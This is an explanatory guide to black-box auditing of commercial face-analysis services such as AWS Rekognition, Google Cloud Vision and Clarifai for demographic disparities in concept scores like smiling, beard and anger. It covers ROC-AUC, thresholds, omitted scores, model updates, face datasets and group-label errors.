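# Auditing a commercial image-classification model for demographic disparity in facial concept scores

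## What the audit measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a list of names for what the photograph probably contains. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and some smaller companies rent out such programs over the internet. The customer sends an image and gets the list back, but never sees the model or the photographs used to train it. Each name on the list stands for a concept. Clarifai's *Basic Concepts*, an old manual from one of the smaller companies, defines a concept as a class to associate with images. A concept may be concrete, like "dog", or abstract, like "love", and some companies call it a "label" or "tag" instead. Each concept comes with a concept score, usually between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, the help page for the classifier that Amazon's cloud division sells, gives the example of a beach photograph that scores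 99 for "Water" and 35 for "Palm Tree", which means the picture probably contains water and probably doesn't contain a palm tree.

AWS's *FaceDetail* specifies the attributes returned for a face, including age range, gender, beard, moustache, smile, eyeglasses, open eyes, open mouth and a set of emotions. Google Cloud's *Detect faces* describes a shorter list (joy, sorrow, anger, surprise and a few others) and grades the emotions in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", rather than numbers. Other services draw on thousands of general concepts. *Gender Slopes* (2020), a study of four commercial classifiers, raised the concern that these may include occupations such as "doctor" and judgements such as "attractive", and that some groups might get the flattering ones more often.

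A confidence score can refer to the absence of a feature. AWS's *偵測映像中的人臉*, the Chinese edition of its guide to detecting faces, contains a sample reply for a young woman with the entry "beard: false, 77.5". The 77.5 is the confidence that she has no beard, so an auditor who recorded it as a beard score would wrongly conclude that she probably has one.

AWS says customers use this output to make photo libraries searchable, improve ad targeting, and moderate social networks and dating sites. Remote-proctoring software, which watches exam candidates through a webcam, can use similar output to check that a face is in view. Social scientists use such output because labelling images by hand is slow. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison in which Google's service coded 1,818 images in under five minutes, while a human coder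 needed nearly 35 hours.

Errors in the output affect all of these uses. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers that screen for sexual content and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of ordinary daily activities. In research, the harm is harder to notice. *Invisible in Search?* (2025) used Amazon's service to estimate the gender, age and emotions of people in Google's image results for Holocaust victims. If such a service tends to rate one sex as happier than the other, a study of this kind can report that bias as a fact about the pictures.

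### Face analysis and face recognition

The audit measures face analysis, in which a program describes a face without working out whose it is. Face recognition establishes identity, either by comparing two photographs or by searching a stored collection for a match. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated), a web page from the US standards institute NIST, separates the institute's testing of identity verification from its testing of image processing and analysis. Hanaoka (2025), in a set of NIST slides titled *FATE*, sums up recognition as "who is in an image" and puts age estimation under analysis.

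Some companies sell both face recognition and facial classification. Amazon has one product that compares two photographs and returns a similarity score, and another that lists facial attributes. Google Cloud states that its face detection does not support recognizing individuals. The two kinds of system also make different errors: a recognition system can match two strangers or miss a match between two pictures of the same person, whereas a classifier can, for example, miss a smile.

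Facial concept scoring is easy to confuse with face recognition in public discussion. After a follow-up to Gender Shades, the study that made audits of this kind widely known, the think tank ITIF complained in its *Note to Press* that newspapers had presented a test of sex classification as evidence about police face recognition. The complaint seems fair on that point. An auditor who finds unequal smile scores has learned nothing directly about wrongful matches, which would require a different test.

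### One face through the audit

Suppose an auditor sends an image-classification service a photograph of a woman smiling with her lips closed. The service returns scores of 0.62 for "smiling", 0.03 for "beard" and 0.21 for "angry". This is a black-box audit because the auditor can send images and read the scores but cannot inspect the model or its training data.

To check whether the service is right, two people who have not seen its scores look at the photograph and record that the woman is smiling, has no beard and does not look angry. Their record is the ground truth. It makes the photograph a positive for "smiling", because the concept is present, and a negative for "beard" and "angry". The auditor also attaches group labels, here "Black" and "female". A group is everyone in the test set who shares a sex label, an ethnicity label or, as here, both.

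The auditor repeats this for 800 photographs, 200 from each of four groups, and enters the results in a table with a row for each group and a column for each concept. All the figures are invented.

| Group (200 images each) | Smiling | Beard | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 120 positives, ROC-AUC 0.92 | 0 positives, undefined | 4 positives, ROC-AUC 0.81 |
| Black men | 90 positives, ROC-AUC 0.94 | 80 positives, ROC-AUC 0.96 | 22 positives, ROC-AUC 0.84 |
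| White women | 130 positives, ROC-AUC 0.97 | 0 positives, undefined | 5 positives, ROC-AUC 0.93 |
| White men | 100 positives, ROC-AUC 0.97 | 60 positives, ROC-AUC 0.98 | 20 positives, ROC-AUC 0.91 |

Each table entry is a group-concept cell. The woman in the photograph is one of the 120 positives in the cell for Black women and "smiling", and one of the 196 negatives in the cell two columns to the right. Prevalence is the share of a group's images that are positive for a concept, so the prevalence of smiling in the images of Black women is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

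ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative, with a tie counting as half. For "smiling", a value of 1 means that every smiling face in the group scores higher than every unsmiling one, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. The measure needs at least one positive and one negative. No woman in this test set has a beard, so the two cells for women and "beard" are empty and have no ROC-AUC. The cell for Black women and "angry" is sparse. Its ROC-AUC is based on four photographs, so the estimate is too imprecise to use alone.

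A threshold turns a score into a decision. If a smiling woman's smile score is between 0.5 and 0.7, a customer with a threshold of 0.5 will count her as smiling, while one with a threshold of 0.7 will miss her, which is a false negative. A false positive is a smile reported on a face without one. Customers are expected to choose their own thresholds. AWS applies a default of 50 out of 100 to its general labels and advises customers who cannot tolerate false positives to discard low scores. ITIF quotes Amazon documentation that recommended 99 or more wherever a wrong classification could harm the person in the picture. A default threshold can also leave the auditor with missing scores, since a service may omit concepts that score below it.

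### Three kinds of disparity

Two groups can differ in their average scores, in their error rates at a threshold, or in how well the service ranks their positives above their negatives. Any of these differences can occur without the other two. In the invented scores below, each group has four negatives and four positives, and the threshold is 0.5.

| What differs | Group | Negatives | Positives | Average | Errors at 0.5 | ROC-AUC |
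|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.40 | none | 1.00 |
| | B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.60 | none | 1.00 |
| Error rate | A | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50 | none | 1.00 |
| | B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 false positive | 1.00 |
| Ranking | A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 false positive, 1 false negative | 0.94 |
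| | B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 false positive, 1 false negative | 0.81 |

In the top pair, every score in group B is 0.20 higher. This difference wouldn't affect a customer who uses a threshold of 0.5, but it would give a wrong answer to a researcher who averages smile scores to compare how happy two groups look.

In the middle pair, the groups' average scores are the same, even among the negatives alone, but one unsmiling face in group B scores above the threshold. The disparity disappears if the threshold is moved to 0.7. *Local Law 144* (2023), a study of metrics for auditing hiring software, simulates a similar problem with averages. Two groups of candidates both average close to 50, and the lower halves of their scores match. The upper half centres on 70 for one group and 80 for the other, so the lower-scoring group starts to pass less often once the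 cut-off exceeds 50. The ratio of the two averages barely reflects this difference in pass rates.

In the bottom pair, the average scores and error counts match across the two groups, but the service still ranks group B's faces less accurately. This matters most in applications without a threshold, such as a photo search that sorts results from highest to lowest score.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) separates these effects using simulated scores, then finds them in a working product, a classifier that rates how toxic an online comment is. Among artificial test comments containing the word "homosexual", an early version ranked toxic comments above harmless ones almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.98. But it scored the harmless ones so high that a toxic comment from the rest of the test set outranked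 them only 43% of the time. At many thresholds, the classifier would have labeled harmless comments with that word as toxic. The same arithmetic applies to scores for faces.

The 43% figure comes from a comparison across groups. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposed such a measure for any two groups, called cross-group AUC, which is the probability that a positive example from one group scores higher than a negative example from the other. A table with only within-group values, like the one for the 800 photographs, would have shown nearly perfect scores for the toxicity classifier.

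### When a difference is correct

Average scores can differ between groups even when a classifier makes no errors. In the table of 800 photographs, 40% of the Black men have beards and none of the women do. A perfect classifier, scoring 1 for every face with a beard and 0 for every face without one, would average 0.40 for the Black men and 0 for the women. That gap shouldn't be closed, because the classifier could close it only by missing beards or detecting beards that aren't there.

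*Fairmetrics* (2025), which describes a software package for fairness testing, defines "statistical parity" as a comparison of how often each group gets a positive prediction, regardless of the true label. "Balance for the positive class" compares average scores among actual positives only, and a matching measure does the same for actual negatives. These two measures remove the effect of differences in prevalence between groups. For example, men and women without beards should get similar beard scores, and if they don't, the scores probably depend on sex as well as facial hair.

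Anger is a harder case. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. According to the extract in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of AI incidents and company disclosures, both assigned more negative emotion to Black players than to white ones, and one of them, Face++, scored Black players as angrier even when Rhue controlled for how much they smiled. Sex affects who grows a beard, but there is no reason to expect ethnicity to change what an angry face looks like. One group of players may still have scowled more for the camera, which could explain the raw gap without bias. Rhue's control for smiling removes much of that doubt, but probably not all of it, because two people with the same faint smile can hold their brows differently.

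*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) comes closer to checking model output against the truth. Among the faces to which two academic models assigned a negative emotion, 33% of the people whom observers saw as Black were visibly smiling, compared with 23.4% of those seen as white. The gap is in the same direction as Rhue's, but the percentages depend partly on how often each group smiled in the photographs. If the people seen as Black smiled more often, some of the gap would appear even if the models' error rates were equal for both groups.

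An auditor needs ground truth before calling a gap in anger scores between demographic groups an error, and has to be clear about what that ground truth describes. AWS warns that its emotion scores describe only the appearance of a face, and that a person pretending to look sad may not be sad. The matching ground truth is whether the face looks angry to people, so it can reflect the annotators' own prejudices.

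Some concepts, such as "attractive", have no independent fact to check scores against. An auditor can ask raters to judge who is attractive, but the ROC-AUC will then measure agreement with those raters. The auditor can instead state a norm, for instance that average scores for "attractive" should not differ by ethnicity, and test the service against it. Schwemmer and colleagues state a norm for factual labels too. They argue that if men and women in a set of photographs wear suits equally often, the service should return the label "suit" equally often for each. Because a service reports only some of the labels that would be true, it can fail this test by returning "suit" mainly for the men, without mislabeling any photograph.

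## Getting scores from a commercial service

Whether "suit" appears in a reply depends on the model and on limits the company applies before it returns the list. An auditor can change some of these limits and has to allow for the rest, because a score the service withholds can look like a mistake by the model.

### From upload to reply

The auditor's program sends the photograph, or a link to a stored copy, with the settings for that request. AWS accepts JPEG and PNG files at least 80 pixels on each side, up to 5 MB if the program sends the image itself and 15 MB if it links to a copy in Amazon's storage. Phones often store a portrait sideways, with a note in the file about which way up it goes. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for the operation that returns general labels, the service uses that note to correct a JPEG but doesn't correct a PNG. An auditor who converts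 such photographs to PNG without rotating them first would be testing the service on sideways faces, which can affect the scores.

The service scores general labels for the whole picture and doesn't need to find a face. Facial attributes come from a different operation, which, according to AWS's *DetectFaces*, locates up to the 100 largest faces in the image and returns a separate set of details for each. A smile score therefore belongs to a particular face, but if a picture shows two people, the auditor can't tell which of them a general label describes. Using photographs with one face avoids the problem.

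The service then filters the scores before replying. By default, AWS's face operation returns only the position of the face, its landmarks and pose, the image quality, and the confidence that it is a face. The auditor has to request smile, beard and emotions by name, or request everything with the setting "ALL". Smile and beard come back as true or false with a confidence. The auditor should convert these to a single scale by keeping the confidence if the answer is "true" and subtracting it from 100 if the answer is "false". The "beard: false, 77.5" in AWS's sample reply becomes a beard score of 22.5. This conversion assumes that the confidences for "true" and "false" add up to 100. A "false" with a confidence below 50 would be evidence against that.

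A failed request is different from an omitted concept. AWS returns separate error messages for oversized images, wrong formats, too many requests at once and faults on its own side. If the auditor's program stores a failed request as an empty list, failures caused by a busy server will look like a run of low scores.

### Default limits

| Operation | Default reply | Settings that change it |
|---|---|---|
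| AWS, general labels | Labels scoring at least 55 out of 100, up to 1,000 of them | `MinConfidence` (0 to 100), `MaxLabels` (at most 1,000), filters by label name or category |
| AWS, facial attributes | No smile, beard or emotion scores | `Attributes` (a list of names, or "ALL") |
| Google Cloud, general labels | 10 labels | `maxResults` |
| Clarifai, general concepts | The 20 highest-scoring concepts | `max_concepts` (1 to 200), `min_value` (a minimum score), `select_concepts` (named concepts only) |

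AWS's reference page gives the default minimum as 55, while its FAQ page gives 50. An auditor can avoid relying on the default by setting the minimum in every request.

Google Cloud and Clarifai's *Advanced Inference Options* give defaults for the number of results. To find out whether either service also applies a minimum score, the auditor can request the longest list allowed and check the lowest score across several hundred replies. If no score is below 0.50, there is probably a minimum at that level. Google also returns two numbers for each label. "Score" is the confidence, and "topicality" rates how relevant the label is to the picture as a whole. If a program reads topicality by mistake, the results will look plausible but won't measure confidence.

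### Attributes withdrawn and still on sale

On 19 February 2020, Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person". Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* explain that Google made the change because a person's gender "cannot be inferred by appearance". Google's face detection still rates emotions and reports headwear.

Microsoft went further in June 2022, when it closed its detection of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup to new customers and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. The company cited the risk of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* now lists emotion and gender as retired. The other five are "limited", so a customer can write to the company and argue for a responsible use. The attributes still generally offered mostly concern the photograph or things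 worn on the face: blur, exposure, noise, head pose, glasses, masks, headwear and whether something blocks the eyes, forehead or mouth.

In late 2026, AWS still sells all the facial attributes that Microsoft withdrew except hair and makeup. AWS closed its bulk image analysis to new customers on 30 April 2026, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, so a new auditor has to send photographs one at a time.

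Nebius (2026), a cloud company, announced on 12 May that Clarifai's core engineering and research team was joining it. According to Clarifai's *The next chapter*, the deal excludes the company's "legacy computer vision models". Auditors should check that those models still respond before building a test set around them.

These withdrawals also make old audits hard to repeat. A researcher who found a disparity in Microsoft's emotion scores in 2021 can no longer test whether the company fixed it.

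### Missing scores

Suppose an auditor tests "smiling" on ten positives and ten negatives, with a minimum score of 55. The service returns scores for six of the positives. It omits the concept for the other four and for all ten negatives.

There are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair a positive with a negative. In 60 of these pairs the positive has a score and the negative doesn't, so the positive must have scored higher. In the other 40, both scores are missing. If the auditor counts those as ties, each contributes half:

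ROC-AUC = (60 + 40 × ½) / 100 = 0.80

The replies are consistent with any ROC-AUC from 0.60 to 1.00, because the true value depends on scores that the auditor can't see. If the four missing positives scored 50 and the negatives scored 10, the positives rank higher in all 40 pairs and the ROC-AUC is 1.00. If the missing positives scored 5, they rank lower in all 40 pairs and the ROC-AUC is 0.60.

The width of that range is the share of positives omitted multiplied by the share of negatives omitted, here 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. A service that works well omits nearly all the negatives, so in practice the width is close to the share of positives it omits.

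Omitting more scores from one group than from another can create a gap between groups whose faces the model ranks equally well. In this invented example, every score in group B is 10 points lower than the corresponding score in group A, and the minimum is again 55.

| Group | Ten positives | Ten negatives | True ROC-AUC | Omissions as ties | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | six at 70, four at 60 | all at 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
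| B | six at 60, four at 50 | all at 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 1.00 |

The model scores every smiling face above every unsmiling one in both groups, yet the auditor measures a gap of 0.20 in ROC-AUC. The groups differ in their average scores, and the minimum makes this look like a difference in ranking. A customer who keeps the same minimum is still affected, because four smiling people in group B get no smile label. The 0.20 gap therefore fairly describes the output this customer receives but misrepresents the model's ability to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones.

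A limit on the number of concepts is harder to handle, because the cut-off differs from one photograph to the next. In a crowded street scene, twenty other concepts might score above 0.90, so the service would omit "smiling" at 0.88. A plain portrait might list "smiling" at 0.40. Treating the omitted score as the lower one would reverse their order. The auditor knows only that the omitted score was no higher than the lowest score listed for the same photograph.

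The auditor can still calculate the range. For the lower end, the auditor gives every omitted positive a score of 0 and every omitted negative the highest score it could have had. For the upper end, the auditor does the reverse. If one group's photographs have busier backgrounds, that group will lose more scores for reasons unrelated to faces.

### Recovering the scores, or reporting the range

The best remedy is to get the missing scores. With AWS's general labels, the auditor can set the minimum score to 0, but some scores may still be missing because the service has thousands of labels and returns at most 1,000 per image. Adding a filter for the exact labels under test should solve this. Clarifai's `select_concepts` filters in the same way, and `max_concepts` can be set up to 200, or higher by arrangement with the company.

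Clarifai's concept names are case-sensitive, and errors in them can go unnoticed. The service returns an error if every name in a request is wrong, but if only some are wrong, it returns scores for the others with the status "Mixed Success". A program that doesn't check the status will then record the misspelt concept as omitted. It is also worth testing the settings on a few easy negatives before the main run. A request for "beard" on clean-shaven faces should return low scores, and if it returns nothing, some limit is still in force.

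When some scores can't be obtained, the auditor can count them as ties and report the range beside the result. The tie value describes how well the delivered output ranks faces, and the range shows how far the result from the model's full scores could differ. When comparing two groups, the range of the gap runs from the first group's lowest value minus the second's highest to the first's highest minus the second's lowest. In the example above, group A's advantage could be anything from 0.00 to 0.40, so the audit hasn't shown that the model ranks faces better in one group than in the other. This range accounts only for the missing scores, not for the uncertainty from testing just twenty photographs per group.

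Dropping the images with missing scores is wrong because the service often got the omitted positives wrong and usually got the omitted negatives right. In group B as it stands, dropping them would leave six positives and no negatives, so there would be no ROC-AUC to report. If one of group B's negatives instead scored 58, the true ROC-AUC would be 0.96, because that face would outrank the four positives at 50. Dropping the images with missing scores would leave six positives at 60 and one negative at 58, which gives 1.00. If the same negative scored 90, the true value would be 0.90, but dropping would give 0.00, because the only remaining negative would outrank every remaining positive.

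### Faces that the service does not find

When an auditor requests facial attributes, the service can also return no scores for a photograph because it didn't detect a face. AWS warns that its detector works best on frontal faces and may miss those that are turned away or partly covered. Blur, noise and small face size can prevent detection too. Microsoft's detector needs a face of at least 36 by 36 pixels in an image of up to 1920 by 1080, and AWS trained its system on faces larger than 32 pixels on the shorter side. An auditor can rule out size as a cause by using only large faces.

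Failure to detect a face is itself a result, so the auditor should report the detection rate for each group before any ROC-AUC. The invented figures below show how much an audit can miss without these rates.

| Group | Smiling people | Face detected | Reported as smiling | Share of detected | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 120 | 102 | 96 | 94% | 80% |
| White men | 100 | 98 | 92 | 94% | 92% |

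A customer sorting photographs by smile would miss one in five of the smiling Black women and about one in twelve of the smiling white men, because the service failed to detect the women's faces more often. An audit that covered only detected faces would show no disparity, since the service recognised smiles equally often in both groups once it had found a face.

An auditor shouldn't treat undetected faces as low scores when computing the ROC-AUC. An omitted label usually means that the model scored the concept below some limit, but a missed face gives no information about whether the person is smiling. To include these faces in a range of possible ROC-AUC values, the auditor has to let each one's score take any value from 0 to 100.

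### Updates to the model

A company can replace the model during an audit without requiring any change to the program that sends the requests. AWS says it updates its label models "frequently", and it returns a version number with each set of labels. Its face operation returns no version number, so the reply would not show that the model behind the smile scores had been updated.

Google reassigns its model names as it releases new models. A new model first appears as "builtin/latest" and usually becomes the default, "builtin/stable", after 90 days. The previous model then stays available as "builtin/legacy", often for another 90 days. Google released a new label model on 23 August 2024, which put the planned switch around 21 November. An audit that ran through late November on the default setting could have mixed scores from two models. Google doesn't always follow this schedule. In October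 2020 it gave customers 30 days to test another label model and then took 49 days to make it the default. In May 2022 it switched its text-reading model on the 2nd, went back to the old one by the 5th because of a bug, and had switched again by the 20th.

A new model can change results even if its accuracy is similar. Google Cloud's *Service announcements* (2021) warned customers that an improved text-reading model would change the distribution of confidence scores. If the same happened with smile scores, the update would change the share of faces that pass a threshold of 0.7.

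Clarifai lets customers specify a fixed model version. Clarifai's *Making Predictions* recommends this because requests otherwise go to the latest version. The sample reply in Clarifai's *Prediction Parameters*, dated December 2023, comes from a version created in March 2018, so a fixed version can stay in service for years.

For every request, the auditor should log the time, the settings, any version number and the complete reply. If there is no version number, the auditor can check for model changes by sending the same 50 photographs at the start, middle and end of the audit and comparing the scores. If the scores shift, the main results may mix two models, and it is safest to run everything again. Sending the photographs in random order also helps, because if all the photographs of women go first and those of men a week later, an update in between will look like a difference between women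 and men.

Submitting the same photograph more than once also shows whether its score changes. If it does, the auditor can average several scores and report how much they vary. Ten scores for one photograph still describe only one face, so counting them as ten photographs would make the results look far more precise than they are.

### Cost and terms of use

AWS bills for each image analysed and charges separately for labels and facial attributes. Sending the 800 photographs through both operations makes 1,600 billable images, and repeating the run brings the total to 3,200. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand images, that comes to $3.20. For an audit of this size, paying people to label the photographs will almost certainly cost more than the scores.

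Access can be a bigger obstacle than price. Microsoft restricts its face service to customers and partners that it manages directly, and they have to apply, so an outside auditor may be unable to use it. Before uploading anything to any service, the auditor should check the contract for rules on publishing test results, sending pictures of identifiable people and storing the service's responses. AWS says its face operation stores no data, but the auditor should still check the contract and privacy terms for what the company may do with uploaded images. The auditor should save a dated copy of the terms with the results.

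### Language models that answer in text

An auditor can give the same photographs to a multimodal language model, a system that takes text and images together and replies in writing. The auditor writes a question, such as "Is this person smiling?", and has to turn the answer into a number. The model has no fixed list of concepts and no minimum score.

A model that answers only yes or no may still distinguish most pairs of photographs, but every pair with the same answer is a tie. ROC-AUC then equals the average of the share of positives that get a "yes" and the share of negatives that get a "no". A model that answers yes for 80% of smiling faces and no for 90% of unsmiling ones has a ROC-AUC of 0.85. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 gives a finer scale, although the model may use only a few round numbers. Some providers also return the probability of each possible next word, and the probability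 of "yes" can serve as the concept score.

The questions "Is this person smiling?" and "Does this person look happy?" may produce different gaps between groups, so the auditor should fix the wording in advance, try a few alternatives and publish all of them. Each concept needs a separate request, since an answer about anger could influence the next answer about smiling. Replies can also vary when the same request is sent again, so the auditor must repeat each one. With ten repeats, the share of "yes" answers can be used as a score.

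A language model may also refuse to answer, particularly when asked whether someone is attractive. The auditor should report refusals by group, as with undetected faces, because a model that refuses more often for one group is treating that group differently. A refusal doesn't imply a low score, so the order of any pair that includes one is unknown. If the model refuses 10% of positives and 10% of negatives, both images have scores in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, and the possible range for ROC-AUC is 0.19 wide.

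## Choosing the faces and labelling them

A test set consists of photographs of faces, a group label for each person, and a label for each concept under test. These often come from different people. For example, one team may have downloaded the photographs from a website and paid strangers to guess each person's ethnicity, but not recorded who was smiling. The auditor then has to add the missing labels and check the existing ones, because a labelling mistake can look exactly like a mistake by the service.

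### Five collections of faces

| Collection | Size | Source | Consent | Sex and ethnicity labels | Facial concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database | 597 people in the main set | Standardised photographs of people in the US | Yes | Self-declared, four ethnic groups | Posed expressions, ratings of attractiveness and other traits |
| FairFace | 108,501 images | Mostly Flickr | None reported | Three crowd workers per face, seven ethnic groups | None |
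| UTKFace | About 20,000 faces | Older face collections and web searches | None reported | Not self-declared, groups include White, Black, Asian and Indian | None |
| CelebA | 202,599 images | Celebrity photographs from online media | None reported | "Male" or not, by unknown annotators, no ethnicity | Smiling, Eyeglasses, Attractive and dozens more |
| FHIBE | 10,318 images of 1,981 people | Paid participants in 81 countries and areas | Yes, and people can withdraw it | Self-declared pronouns and ancestry | Facial hair, hair, eye colour, facial marks |

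The *Chicago Face Database* comes closest to having good labels of both kinds. According to its University of Chicago home page, the people in it are aged 17 to 65, independent judges have rated them on traits such as attractiveness, and the main set has a neutral picture of everyone and a happy picture of some. But splitting the 597 people by sex and four ethnic groups leaves an average of 75 per group. A posed happy face is also easy to tell from a neutral one, so a service could do well on these pictures and still miss the faint smiles in ordinary snapshots.

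FairFace has far more faces and finer ethnic groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Its only other labels are sex and age. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of the photographs from a public Flickr collection to avoid relying on pictures of public figures, which professional photographers usually take, and because actors may be better looking than most people. They also criticise searching the web for phrases like "Asian boy", a method used to build UTKFace, because the results may be stereotypical.

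Each photograph in CelebA has 40 yes-or-no labels, but none for ethnicity. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, note that the dataset's documentation contains little about who assigned the labels or how the labellers settled doubtful cases.

FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark from Sony's AI division, has the most carefully collected group labels. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, asked people to submit photographs of themselves, sign a consent form and state their own pronouns and ancestry. Its concept labels are more limited and don't cover smiling or attractiveness.

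Its terms of use may be a bigger obstacle. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that nobody may use the images to evaluate tools for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, which rules out an audit of "angry" scores. A strict reading might also rule out testing AWS's beard scores, because the same operation rates emotion and gender. The terms also forbid redistributing the images, so an auditor should ask Sony in writing whether uploading them to another company is allowed. When someone withdraws consent, users have to delete the old version of the collection, so the auditor should record which version the audit used.

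Some newer collections cover other gaps. Meta's FACET (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) has 32,000 images, which trained annotators labelled for eyewear, facial hair, and perceived gender presentation and skin tone, but not for smiling or ethnicity. Meyers, Garay and Pauker (2024) built a set with self-declared labels for Pacific Islander, Southeast Asian and multiracial people, plus ratings of attractiveness. Kärkkäinen and Joo had dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans from FairFace because they found very few examples.

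Cost is one reason so few sets have good labels of both kinds. Xiang and colleagues paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318, which works out to roughly $30 per usable image. Fixed costs were another $450,000. Adding the missing labels to an existing set is much cheaper. Labelling 800 photographs for three concepts with three annotators takes 7,200 judgements, which would cost $360 at a hypothetical 5 cents each.

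### Who decides the group

A group label can come from the person in the photograph, from someone looking at it, or from a program. Self-declared labels suit an audit of whether a service works equally well for people who identify as Black and people who identify as white, while perceived labels suit an audit of whether it works equally well for people whom others see as Black or white. Someone who identifies as Black but whom strangers take for white would be counted as Black in the first audit and white in the second.

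Self-declared labels can still be false. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the person submitting them was not the person pictured. They then searched for 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them online, which suggests that about 3.5% of the people at that stage were still suspect. The data companies paid more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave dishonest participants a reason to claim to belong to those groups.

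FairFace is a typical example of a dataset with perceived labels. Three crowd workers judged each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted a label if at least two workers agreed on it. If all three disagreed, they sent the face to three more workers, and if those disagreed too, they discarded the face. They then trained a model on the accepted labels and rechecked by hand the faces where its prediction differed from the label. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes people whose ethnicity is hard to judge by eye, so an audit that uses FairFace can't measure how a service treats them.

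People often disagree when they label ethnicity from images. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) asked two people to label 648 images from a large web collection. Cohen's kappa for ethnicity was 0.654, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier agreed with the people almost as well, at 0.638. Most of the disagreement was among White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and between East and Southeast Asian people. The classifier therefore agrees with a stranger's guess about as well as a second stranger does, but this doesn't show that it is nearly as accurate as a self-declared label.

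Labelling programs vary a good deal in accuracy. In *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025) tested two popular ones, DeepFace and a model trained by Kärkkäinen and Joo that is also called FairFace. With four ethnic categories, FairFace was right for 88% of faces in one test set, DeepFace for 82% and their best new model for 95%. Sex was easier. In another set, FairFace was right for 96% of faces, DeepFace for 85% and the new model for 98%. FairFace did even better on sex in a third set, but the "true" labels there came from FairFace's own predictions, by majority vote over each person's photographs.

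The programs also sometimes give the same person different ethnic labels in different photographs. Because DeepFace's makers trained it on the FairFace and UTKFace images, its accuracy on those two collections is a poor guide to its accuracy on others.

### What wrong group labels do to a gap

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 smiling people, 900 white and 100 Black. The service detects 90% of the white people's smiles and 80% of the Black people's, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. The auditor doesn't know each person's race and uses a program that labels it correctly for 90% of each group.

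| Program's label | White people | Black people | Smiles detected | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 810 | 10 | 737 of 820 | 89.9% |
| Black | 90 | 90 | 153 of 180 | 85.0% |

The measured gap is 4.9 points, about half the true gap. Nearly all of the error is in the smaller group's rate, because half the people labelled Black are white. With 500 people in each group, the same program would give rates of 89% and 81%, and the gap would shrink only to 8 points.

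Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues give the general rule. Let π(a) be the share of people who truly belong to group a, c(a→g) the probability that the program labels a member of a as g, and p(a) the service's true success rate for group a. With a large enough sample, the measured rate for the label g approaches

m(g) = Σ π(a) · c(a→g) · p(a) / Σ π(a) · c(a→g)

where both sums run over all the groups. The measured rate is an average of the true rates, weighted by who actually ended up under the label. If the auditor has checked a sample by hand and knows the program's error rates, the equations can be solved backwards. In the example, 810w + 10b = 737 and 90w + 90b = 153, which gives back w = 0.9 and b = 0.8. The corrected rates are less precise than rates from true labels, and if the program is little better than guessing, small chance variations can swing them wildly. The rule covers yes-or-no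 outcomes, such as whether the service detected a smile at a given threshold. ROC-AUC compares pairs of faces, so a wrong group label instead puts pairs from two different groups into what should be a within-group figure.

The rule assumes that, within each true group, the program's labelling errors are unrelated to the service's errors. Bad lighting could easily break this assumption. Suppose 900 white people and 100 Black people are smiling, and the service detects 90% of the smiles in each group, missing all the badly lit ones and no others. If the program labels every badly lit white face as Black, the 90 white people whose smiles the service missed now count as Black. The service then appears to detect 100% of white people's smiles and 47% of Black people's, even though the true rates are equal. An auditor therefore can't assume that label errors always make a disparity look smaller.

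Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, take another approach, designed for checking the make-up of face collections. Their test can check, for example, whether dark skin is equally common among the men and the women. They first compare a program's labels with hand labels to estimate how often the program is wrong. If 10% of the people it labels as women are men, they swap a random 10% of the labels between the sexes and rerun the significance test, with a similar step for errors in skin type. They repeat this many times and take the median p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

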